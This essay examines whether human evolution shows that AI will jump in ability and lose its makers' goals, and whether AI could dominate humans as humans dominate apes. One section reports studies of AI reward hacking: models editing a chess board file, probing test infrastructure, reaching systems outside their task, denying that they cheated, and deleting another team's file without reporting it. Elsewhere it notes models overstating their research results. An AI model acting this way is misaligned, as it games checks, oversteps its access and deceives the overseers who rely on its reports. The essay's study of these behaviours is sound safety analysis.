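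Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because moderate gains in capability recently brought a large increase in useful research work. He became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Researchers need computing to run experiments, and a shortage could hold them back however many agents they have. A doubled pace rules out this limit taking effect immediately, but it could still do so later.

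Epoch AI tested the part of research that is hardest to automate by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars of experiments, one model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which suggests poor judgement as much as a shortage of ideas. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

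When OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over AI in coming up with ideas.

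### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 is the best candidate for a jump in AI like the human one. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder (December 2026), took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often and counted 32 solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

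On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers (some 325) came with proofs that a computer can check.

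So a proof checker can directly verify a little under half of these papers. It may also have helped with the others, since a model trained with a checker could become better at judging proofs without one. Mathematics is the field where AI can most easily combine Byrnes's ingredients: models generate ideas, a checker selects the sound ones, and a library of proved results accumulates. A sudden rise in mathematics fits his account well, but it can't show that the same would happen in fields without a checker.

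The number of problems an AI solves can also jump even when its ability improves steadily. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems they could, so the famous open problems lie just beyond the best human work. Such an AI will solve almost none of them for years, then a great many within months of surpassing the best mathematicians. Scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, had been climbing since 2025. Christiano makes a similar point about apes, that a steady rise on one measure produced a leap on another. This is only partly reassuring, because the dangers of AI depend on what it can accomplish, and that may increase suddenly even when the underlying ability was predictable.

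### What the measurements replace

The direct evidence shows that AI performance on tasks a computer can check has improved steadily and very fast, with one clear acceleration around 2024. There are also reasonable grounds to think that progress has accelerated again inside at least one company since late 2025. No model has been far enough above the trend to resemble a jump in ability.

For forecasts of the next year or two, these measurements should replace the analogy with human evolution almost entirely. They cover many models, researchers can repeat them, and they concern AI systems themselves. They give better reasons for a more specific view than either expecting a jump because of the hominin record or dismissing one because of Pope's argument.

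The measurements are a weaker guide to AI that can do research without people, because nobody has yet tested such a system. Trends can also break. Someone who plotted the complexity of stone tools up to 600,000 years ago would have drawn a nearly flat line and expected it to continue. Whether AI will go through a similar change depends on whether it still lacks something as important as whatever hominins lacked then. Byrnes suggests that the missing ability is judgement that works in any field. METR can look for this directly by asking its staff each year whether any of the tests that AI designs are worth using.

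## Whether human desires show that trained systems lose their makers' goals

The sharp left turn argument depends on a claim about motives as well as one about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection shaped humans for genetic fitness, but humans ended up wanting other things, and that AI training may go wrong in the same way.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares complained that people who dispute the title's claim conflate several different claims. The weakest is that people don't literally try to maximise their genetic fitness and often give some of it up for other things. A stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness, the future it made would not be very good.

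Soares supports the weak claim with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module. The module would do a better job of whatever that enjoyment originally did for your ancestors, such as making them settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential mates would find you dull, the person offers to make you more attractive too. A fitness maximiser would accept. In a harsher version, the person offers to kill you and turn your atoms into something that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible.

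Most people would refuse both offers. One reader objected that refusing proves little, since someone secretly maximising fitness would also refuse, to avoid looking strange. But people can ask themselves the question in private, and few will find that they were trying to maximise their number of descendants. Another reader said that evolutionary psychologists stopped believing that animals maximise fitness in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that animals have separate adaptations for tasks such as finding food, choosing mates and helping kin. The weak claim is therefore well supported, and the remaining dispute is over whether it describes a failure.

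### Did selection have a goal?

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that fitness was never the target of selection. Sotala imagines breeding 100 peppered moths for pale wings. One gene has a pale version and a dark version. He chooses which moths breed by how pale they look to him, and this lets through all 36 moths with two pale copies, three quarters of the 48 with one of each, and half of the 16 with two dark copies.

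The pale version's share of the gene pool then rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the pale version increases from 120 copies to 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, or 32.5 for each. The figures 45 and 32.5 are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. He wanted pale moths, and it would be odd to say that he wanted fit ones, because whatever trait he had chosen would have ended up with the higher fitness. The same equations apply if birds do the choosing.

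The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala adds that selection keeps changing direction. Factory soot favoured dark moths in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which gives them an advantage until every surviving competitor is immune. Making the toxin then wastes energy, and soon making the antidote does too. Eventually none of the bacteria has any protection, and the toxin becomes useful again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that grow trunks take light from their neighbours, but once all the plants are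 trees shading each other, they all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

One commenter on Sotala's essay accepted nearly all of this biology but thought the breeder and the birds differed in an important way. The breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to survive. In nature the soot comes first, and colour matters only because it affects survival and reproduction. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working when the opponents improve, but the program is always rewarded for winning.

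Sotala answered that the bacteria seem more like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. The commenter's argument is stronger, because "leave more copies under present conditions" covers both phases of the bacteria's cycle and predicts the switch between them.

The analogy also doesn't depend on natural selection having had a goal in any richer sense. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but doesn't find this reassuring. An AI might similarly conclude that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals, and pursue its own.

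Sotala then separated two versions of the argument. The weaker version, which he accepted, is that a drive keeps operating in new circumstances even if it no longer has its original effect. The stronger version is that behaviour departs so far from the original goal that it becomes unrecognisable. He denied that this happened to humans, since people still eat, make friends, make art and raise children.

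The commenter replied that the weaker version is enough. Drives such as curiosity and the fear of death don't specify what to do, so they can produce completely new behaviour when people learn new things. For almost all of human history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people with the same drives made vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox. An AI could likewise keep the drives it had in training and still act in ways its makers had never seen.

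Sotala is hopeful about AI because selection gave humans a mixture of competing desires, whereas developers could train an AI for a single thing from the start. The AI's goal should therefore be more stable than ours. Another commenter doubts that developers can do this. Training favours every motive that leads to the right behaviour in training, and the intended motive is only one of them. Sotala's hope therefore depends on whether developers can find situations where these motives would lead to different behaviour.

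### Did humans fail?

Yudkowsky thinks human desires stopped leading reliably to reproduction with modern technology, especially contraception. Sotala thinks people have always limited their families. He cites research on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, who killed about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. An infant soon dies without care, so the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Parents also had to want to keep them. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. Modern people may be responding to the burden of children much as foragers did.

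The link between sex and children was never as simple as the story about contraception implies. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more surviving children by giving birth to fewer, but a rich couple who stop at one child are not short of food. Both may weigh the burden of another child in the same way, though doing so probably increases fitness only for the forager.

Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) and calls humanity an alignment success. There are more than 8 billion people and hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees, and he puts the human fitness score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. He thinks Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores the result. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, Cannell would also expect to find ruins left by other intelligent species that had died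 out.

The absence of ruins is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if many species had reached human-level intelligence, but as far as anyone knows only one lineage has, and in that case there would be no ruins whatever the usual rate of failure.

The main reply to Cannell is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large populations. A commenter on his post illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy of B makes everyone reproduce slightly more. Gene A spreads through the whole species, even if this drives the species extinct, and gene B disappears.

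Suppose everyone leaves one surviving offspring on average before A appears, and carriers of A always leave 5 per cent more than non-carriers. Suppose also that as A spreads, everyone leaves fewer offspring, down 20 per cent once everyone carries it. Because carriers still have the 5 per cent advantage, A keeps spreading. But once everyone carries it, each individual leaves an average of only 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring, and the population shrinks by more than four fifths in ten generations.

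Cannell replied that species and groups also compete, which favours defences against genes like A. The commenter agreed that this competition exists but thought it much weaker than competition among genes within a population. Cannell also said that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, as long as humans have not scored zero.

Humans do badly on relative frequency. Most people in rich countries could raise more children than they do. Another commenter on Cannell's post says the world average is still about 2.3 children per woman, but Byrnes notes that most countries are well below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable.

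Selection may eventually correct this. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has three children per woman, the rest have one and a half, and children follow their parents' habits. The first group grows by half each generation while the second shrinks by a quarter, so the first becomes the majority after seven generations, or about two centuries. But this replaces people who want few children without changing what any of them wants. Similarly, AI developers could notice a failure and train a new model, but this would be an adequate correction only if the old one hadn't already done irreparable harm.

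The AI researcher Katja Grace proposes a still broader measure. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), she suggests that selection in its widest sense favours whatever exists and keeps existing, including genes, ideas and rocks. By this standard humans may be doing "astonishingly well", because they might spread to other galaxies and last for a very long time, though she thinks they could also destroy themselves. One reader objected that nothing in the mathematics of selection favours total existence.

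| Measure | How humans have done |
|---|---|
| Number of living members | Far better than any other ape |
| Spreading one's own genes as much as one could | Badly, especially in rich countries |
| Acting on the desires that selection favoured | Mostly well |
| Lasting a very long time | Nobody knows yet |

The second row matters most to a developer who wants an AI to do a particular thing, because it compares what a mind does for the target with what it could do. Cannell's measure suits someone who asks only whether the outcome is a total loss. Even then, it makes the human case look better than it is, because people want food, safety and medicine for their own sake, and these also keep the population large. Another of Grace's readers pointed out that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans pursue them. He would be much more optimistic about AI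 if its makers wanted something the AI would find useful for its own purposes anyway. Human welfare probably wouldn't be useful to an AI in that way.

### Separate training runs

Pope rejects the comparison for a different reason. Developers worry that a model will behave well in training and then, with the same weights, behave badly in use. He points out that no person grew up in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. Brains learn throughout life from rewards and from errors in prediction, so each modern person learns afresh in a new environment. Modern and ancestral humans are therefore two training runs of a similar system, and it would be strange if they had learned the same things.

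Mowshowitz answered that this is hardly reassuring, because if what people value depends so heavily on the details of their upbringing, an AI's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training. Developers keep training more capable models on new data with new methods, so their results too may differ from one run to the next. Pope found this baffling, since an AI's values have to come from its training somehow, and developers choose the training.

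Pope is right about much of the familiar evidence. People who love ice cream, for example, usually grew up with it. Contraception is less clear, because many women who were already adults when the pill appeared in the 1960s took it readily. But they were not abandoning anything their own brains had rewarded, since brains do not reward genetic fitness itself.

Human desires are therefore a better example of a reward that stops matching its target than of a trained mind that behaves differently once in use. A developer's reward can also stop matching its target if it is reused on new tasks, but developers, unlike natural selection, can change the reward when they notice.

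### The story of Ev

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer, because he thinks a designer is more like an AI developer. Ev, a minor goddess, designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to come close to maximising their own inclusive genetic fitness, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food that grows with hunger. She tests some groups in Africa, adjusts the settings, and leaves, returning in 2025.

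If someone had designed humans, much of their behaviour today would surprise her. People care intensely about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. They take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, to change how they pay attention and to prevent pregnancy. She meant their curiosity to make them explore the land around them, but they also use it to explore video games indoors. Byrnes thinks people drift over the generations towards things that satisfy innate drives more and more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl, though he notes that individuals often resist this.

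Byrnes doesn't think we can say whether Ev would be pleased. If people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on a preference she never had to form when she designed people. The same uncertainty underlies the dispute between Cannell and his critics. But she would be surprised either way, and Byrnes expects AI developers to be surprised too, since an AI that can invent technology will have options they never considered.

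The fictional example of Ev rests on a real observation, that human drives have probably changed little in 100,000 years while human behaviour has changed enormously, mostly because people altered their own surroundings. This observation also partly avoids Pope's objection, because it concerns the effects of a fixed set of drives across many learners who each start from scratch.

An obvious objection is that developers won't leave for 100,000 years. They can test an AI before releasing it and supervise it afterwards. Byrnes doubts that testing can give much confidence in an AI that keeps learning, since he has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet has little idea what humanity will be like in the far future. He considers supervision much more important and says it "really changes the mental image".

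If Ev had come back every 20 years, she would have seen refined sugar spread and could have weakened the taste for sweetness in the next generation. She would have faced many small surprises instead of one enormous one. This would have worked only if she understood what she saw and people let her change them. A short time on the calendar can also contain a lot of AI work. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI together did about a century of continuous work in less than four days.

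Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge are more hopeful about supervision, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is sure he opposes it. An AI could learn people's preferences about things that neither it nor they can do yet, and ask when it was unsure. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's wish to obey survives everything it later learns. He also thinks that an AI able to run a company would have to work out new things that nobody could predict, which makes constant supervision harder.

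### What AI systems do when a test can be cheated

Researchers can now look for unintended goals in AI directly. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, by rewarding it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent still jumped over obstacles competently, so its skill had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use, much as people eat too much sugar when it is plentiful.

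These experiments used small networks playing simple games, but they showed, without any appeal to evolution, that an agent can keep its abilities and pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often, which suggests a remedy.

More recent studies mostly concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In one experiment, Palisade Research told models to beat a far stronger chess engine. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. It never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of its runs.

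The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), says that five leading models were each run 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. They searched for published answers, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and a model kept trying until it reached internet services outside the institute and set off an alarm. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

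Telling models not to cheat only partly helps. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33 per cent of runs. Strict rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut this to 8.5 per cent. Four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

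Cheating also spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

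In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

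| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent. Cheating therefore isn't a fixed consequence of training by gradient descent. AISI likewise thinks it depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable the model is. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least.

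That mildly supports Pope's view, which makes it unsurprising that better training can improve capability and behaviour together. It is not strong evidence against Soares, who expects good behaviour in tests until a system is much more capable. Some cheating may also have escaped notice. According to the Chinese report, the institute could not catch every case by reading the models' written reasoning.

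### What the human case adds

The AI experiments show, independently of the evolution analogy, that training often produces behaviour its designers did not intend. They also show how much the rate of such behaviour varies and which changes reduce it, which a single case such as human evolution can't do. CoinRun is therefore better evidence than the human taste for ice cream that a trained system can pursue the wrong thing.

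However, cheating doesn't show what goal a model has, and AISI cautions that it does not imply a human-like intention to deceive. A model that edits a chess file may have a lasting goal of winning by any means, or it may have a habit of doing whatever passes the check. A habit might disappear under a better test, while a lasting goal would affect everything the model did. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, so the effects of at least some cheating extend beyond the task where the model learned it.

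Human history still provides evidence about what can happen over long periods without correction. Most AI tests last hours or days, and researchers can stop them. No AI experiment comes close to human history, in which drives have operated for thousands of generations while people transformed the conditions they lived in. The result suggests that drives can keep working as they always did and still produce outcomes their designer would not have predicted. That is a reason to be careful about leaving capable AIs unsupervised for long stretches, especially if they can change their own surroundings. It provides little evidence about a model whose developers check its work every day and retrain it when they find a problem.

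## Whether AI would stand to humans as humans stand to other apes

AI could come to dominate humans even if its capabilities grew gradually and its training went roughly as planned. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that humans are dominant because of a few abilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He reasoned that if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way.

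The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he defines it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. He notes that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow.

### A relation of power

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves. He concludes that humans will then have to keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than they are. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Humans have this kind of power over gorillas, because a government can clear a forest whatever the gorillas want.

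This definition doesn't mention how the stronger party became strong, so Pope's objection that humans and AI gain capability in different ways has less force here. If AI overtook people in small steps over thirty years, without losing what it had learned along the way, people would end up just as dependent on it as if it had overtaken them in a weekend, though they would have had longer to prepare.

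Causes do matter to Russell's first step, because the best-known evidence that intelligence brings power is the human case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but they don't control leopards, which sometimes kill them. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Something more specific than intelligence seems to separate humans from other animals, and the author sees no strong reason to be confident that a similar divide will separate AI from humans.

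### Language and technology as unrepeatable steps

Magnus Vinding argued in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that AI is unlikely to differ from humans as much as humans differ from chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language and chimpanzees don't, so any educated person can learn some physics and no chimpanzee can. Vinding also thinks only humans improve on their ancestors' inventions, though some researchers now think a few other animals do this to a limited extent. He calls gaining each of these two abilities a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. A more intelligent AI could predict the motion of the planets slightly better than people do, but that would be a small gain compared with going from no physics to the physics we have. It could also harvest more energy or store more knowledge, but humans already increase both every year.

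Vinding also denies that these steps came mainly from better individual brains. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them. Like Pope, he attributes their descendants' power to culture, which many brains built up by exchanging ideas. The evidence that culture explains most of the recent rise in human capability supports this view. Vinding concludes that people who attribute the human advantage to brains will expect too much from a better "brain" inside one machine.

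Bostrom's version of the argument already allows for some of this. In the Oxford Martin School's account, human brains are only slightly more sophisticated than gorillas' brains, and millennia of toolmaking compounded the advantage. The fact that tools widened the advantage does not make gorillas any less dependent on humans.

Vinding notes that chimpanzees beat humans at some mental tasks, including tests of working memory. Russell used the same fact against Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than a human" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), that humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees either, and that this is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans let them. Humans might similarly remain better than AI at some tasks and still lose control.

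A larger problem for Vinding's argument is that one group can dominate another without having any ability that the other entirely lacks. By 1914 European states ruled most of Africa, whose people had language, metalworking and long-distance trade. The differences in weapons, transport and organisation were all matters of degree. Most of these countries became independent within about sixty years, however, partly because their people could learn and use whatever their rulers knew, which gorillas cannot do with human knowledge. Vinding may therefore be right that humans' relation to AI would differ from apes' relation to humans, but AI could still dominate humans.

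Vinding himself argues mainly against two other ideas, that AI will be incomprehensible to humans and that a single system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He says his points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI".

### Understanding a stronger mind

Vinding takes part of his case from Robin Hanson, who in 1998 invited 34 people to comment on the work of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge had predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared humans faced with such minds to goldfish, permanently clueless about the world around them.

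Hanson replied in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that the comparison assumed a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand one much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. A mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general, he argued, can understand a lot about more capable minds. He added that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one member to grasp. In an earlier message, *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) wrote that "given enough of us and enough time", people could understand just about anything important.

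In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) restated his claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found little to object to in that, and the two then argued about timing.

Hanson's point is a good reason to think people can know something about a more intelligent AI, since they can use economics, game theory and physics to work out some of what it could do. But people can understand an opponent and still lose to it. A strong chess player can often work out after a game why a computer's moves were good, and will still lose the next one. Hanson's phrase "enough time" also matters, because people may be unable to control an AI that acts faster than they can study it, even if they could eventually understand everything it does.

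### AI systems in numbers

If humans became powerful because many brains shared what they learned, it matters how well AI systems can do the same. Russell expects general-purpose AI systems to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race, however many machines they run on. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Every copy would start with the original's skills.

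AI systems already work in groups. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by coordinating about 60 subagents for a day and a half. OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. AI also doesn't have to build up a culture from nothing, because it learns from text people have already written. Another commenter doubts that anyone could have trained a very useful language model in 1950, even with modern computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on. That supports Vinding's view that the power comes from culture, but machines can now draw on that culture too.

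A third commenter agrees with Vinding, arguing that a species either can accumulate knowledge or can't, so AI can differ from humans only in how fast it accumulates it. But a large enough difference in speed might still leave humans as far behind AI as other apes are behind humans. One reader imagined being awake only one day a month while everyone else lived as usual, and expected to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days.

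AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which gives people power over them. Gorillas had no such power over early humans, who didn't need them to survive. People's power over AI would weaken if AI-controlled machines took over the work of keeping AI running, or if economies came to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do unacceptable harm.

### How wide is the human range?

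People who expect AI to far surpass humans often picture a single scale of intelligence, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. On this scale, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost immediately and then go much further. Vinding tests this picture with chess, where a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300 and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. By these figures, the best human is 2,582 points above a beginner and only 718 below perfect play, roughly the opposite of what the scale implies.

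The history of chess programs fits this. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

Current programs have passed Vinding's ceiling. CCRL (2026), a group that plays chess programs against each other, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in a list dated 16 May. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* includes ten programs rated above 3600. A separate CCRL list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103. These lists contain only programs, and Elo ratings measure differences between players in the same pool, so Carlsen's rating and Stockfish's are not directly comparable. Subtracting one from the other anyway gives a gap of 910 points on the May list, only about a third of the distance from beginner to champion. Vinding's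 claim that the human range is wide therefore still holds, although his ceiling was probably too low.

But a small gap in rating can mean near-total defeat. For a player rated *D* points below an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

With *D* at 718, this comes to about 0.016, or 1.6 points in a hundred games. With *D* at 910, it is about half a point. Chess may also leave little room above the best humans because a good enough player can nearly always avoid losing. Business, war and scientific research have no such obvious limit.

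Mathematics offers a more recent test of how long AI takes to cross the human range. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Most problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, took professors and postdoctoral researchers weeks to write. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A Chinese news report, henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts the best score at about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives 6.3 per cent for the leading model that month. The later scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

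| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed 7, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. But even if the errors had made all 19 impossible to get right, a model that solved the rest would have scored 62 per cent on the original test, so the errors can't explain a score of 5 per cent. OpenAI, which made all the models in the table, paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. This access doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch had withheld (55 per cent) than on the others (25 per cent).

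The first three tiers run from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to early doctoral research. In November 2024 leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. AI went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of the professors' problems in under two years, whereas it took four decades to go from novice to champion in chess. The human range in mathematics may be just as wide as in chess, but people had little extra time before AI caught up.

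Some mathematics is harder than Tier 4. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI systems 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra solved two. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts did much more, though on a different and far larger set of problems. A high score in mathematics is also weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. Russell argues that AI abilities are too uneven to measure on a single scale, and that there will be no one moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence".

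### Dependence and what follows from it

The apes' situation shows that a species can lose control of its future to a relative it never fought and could not have foreseen. Gorillas' great strength and chimpanzees' better working memory didn't protect them. Anyone who thinks humans will stay in control merely because they came first or are still better at something has to explain why similar advantages didn't help the apes.

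Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that a side gets its way. Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. Gorillas can't make such commitments or bargain with loggers, but humans could make agreements with an AI or threaten to switch it off. That threat works only as long as humans can carry it out.

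Dependence also does not determine how the stronger side will behave. Gleiser (2014) notes that some people hunt gorillas illegally while others work to preserve them. The gorillas depend on humans in both cases, and their fate varies with what those humans want. Russell's argument for catastrophe therefore also needs the premise that people will give machines objectives that conflict with human welfare. Bostrom separately claims that there is no reason to expect powerful machines to have human-friendly goals by default. The history of apes supports neither claim, because human motives towards gorillas came from human evolution and culture, while an AI's will come from its training.

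Bostrom also points out that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked, because "we get to make the first move". Developers choose how to train an AI and can examine it before giving it any power, while no ape had a say in what the first hominins would want. How much this helps depends on whether developers can identify an AI's goals while they can still change it.
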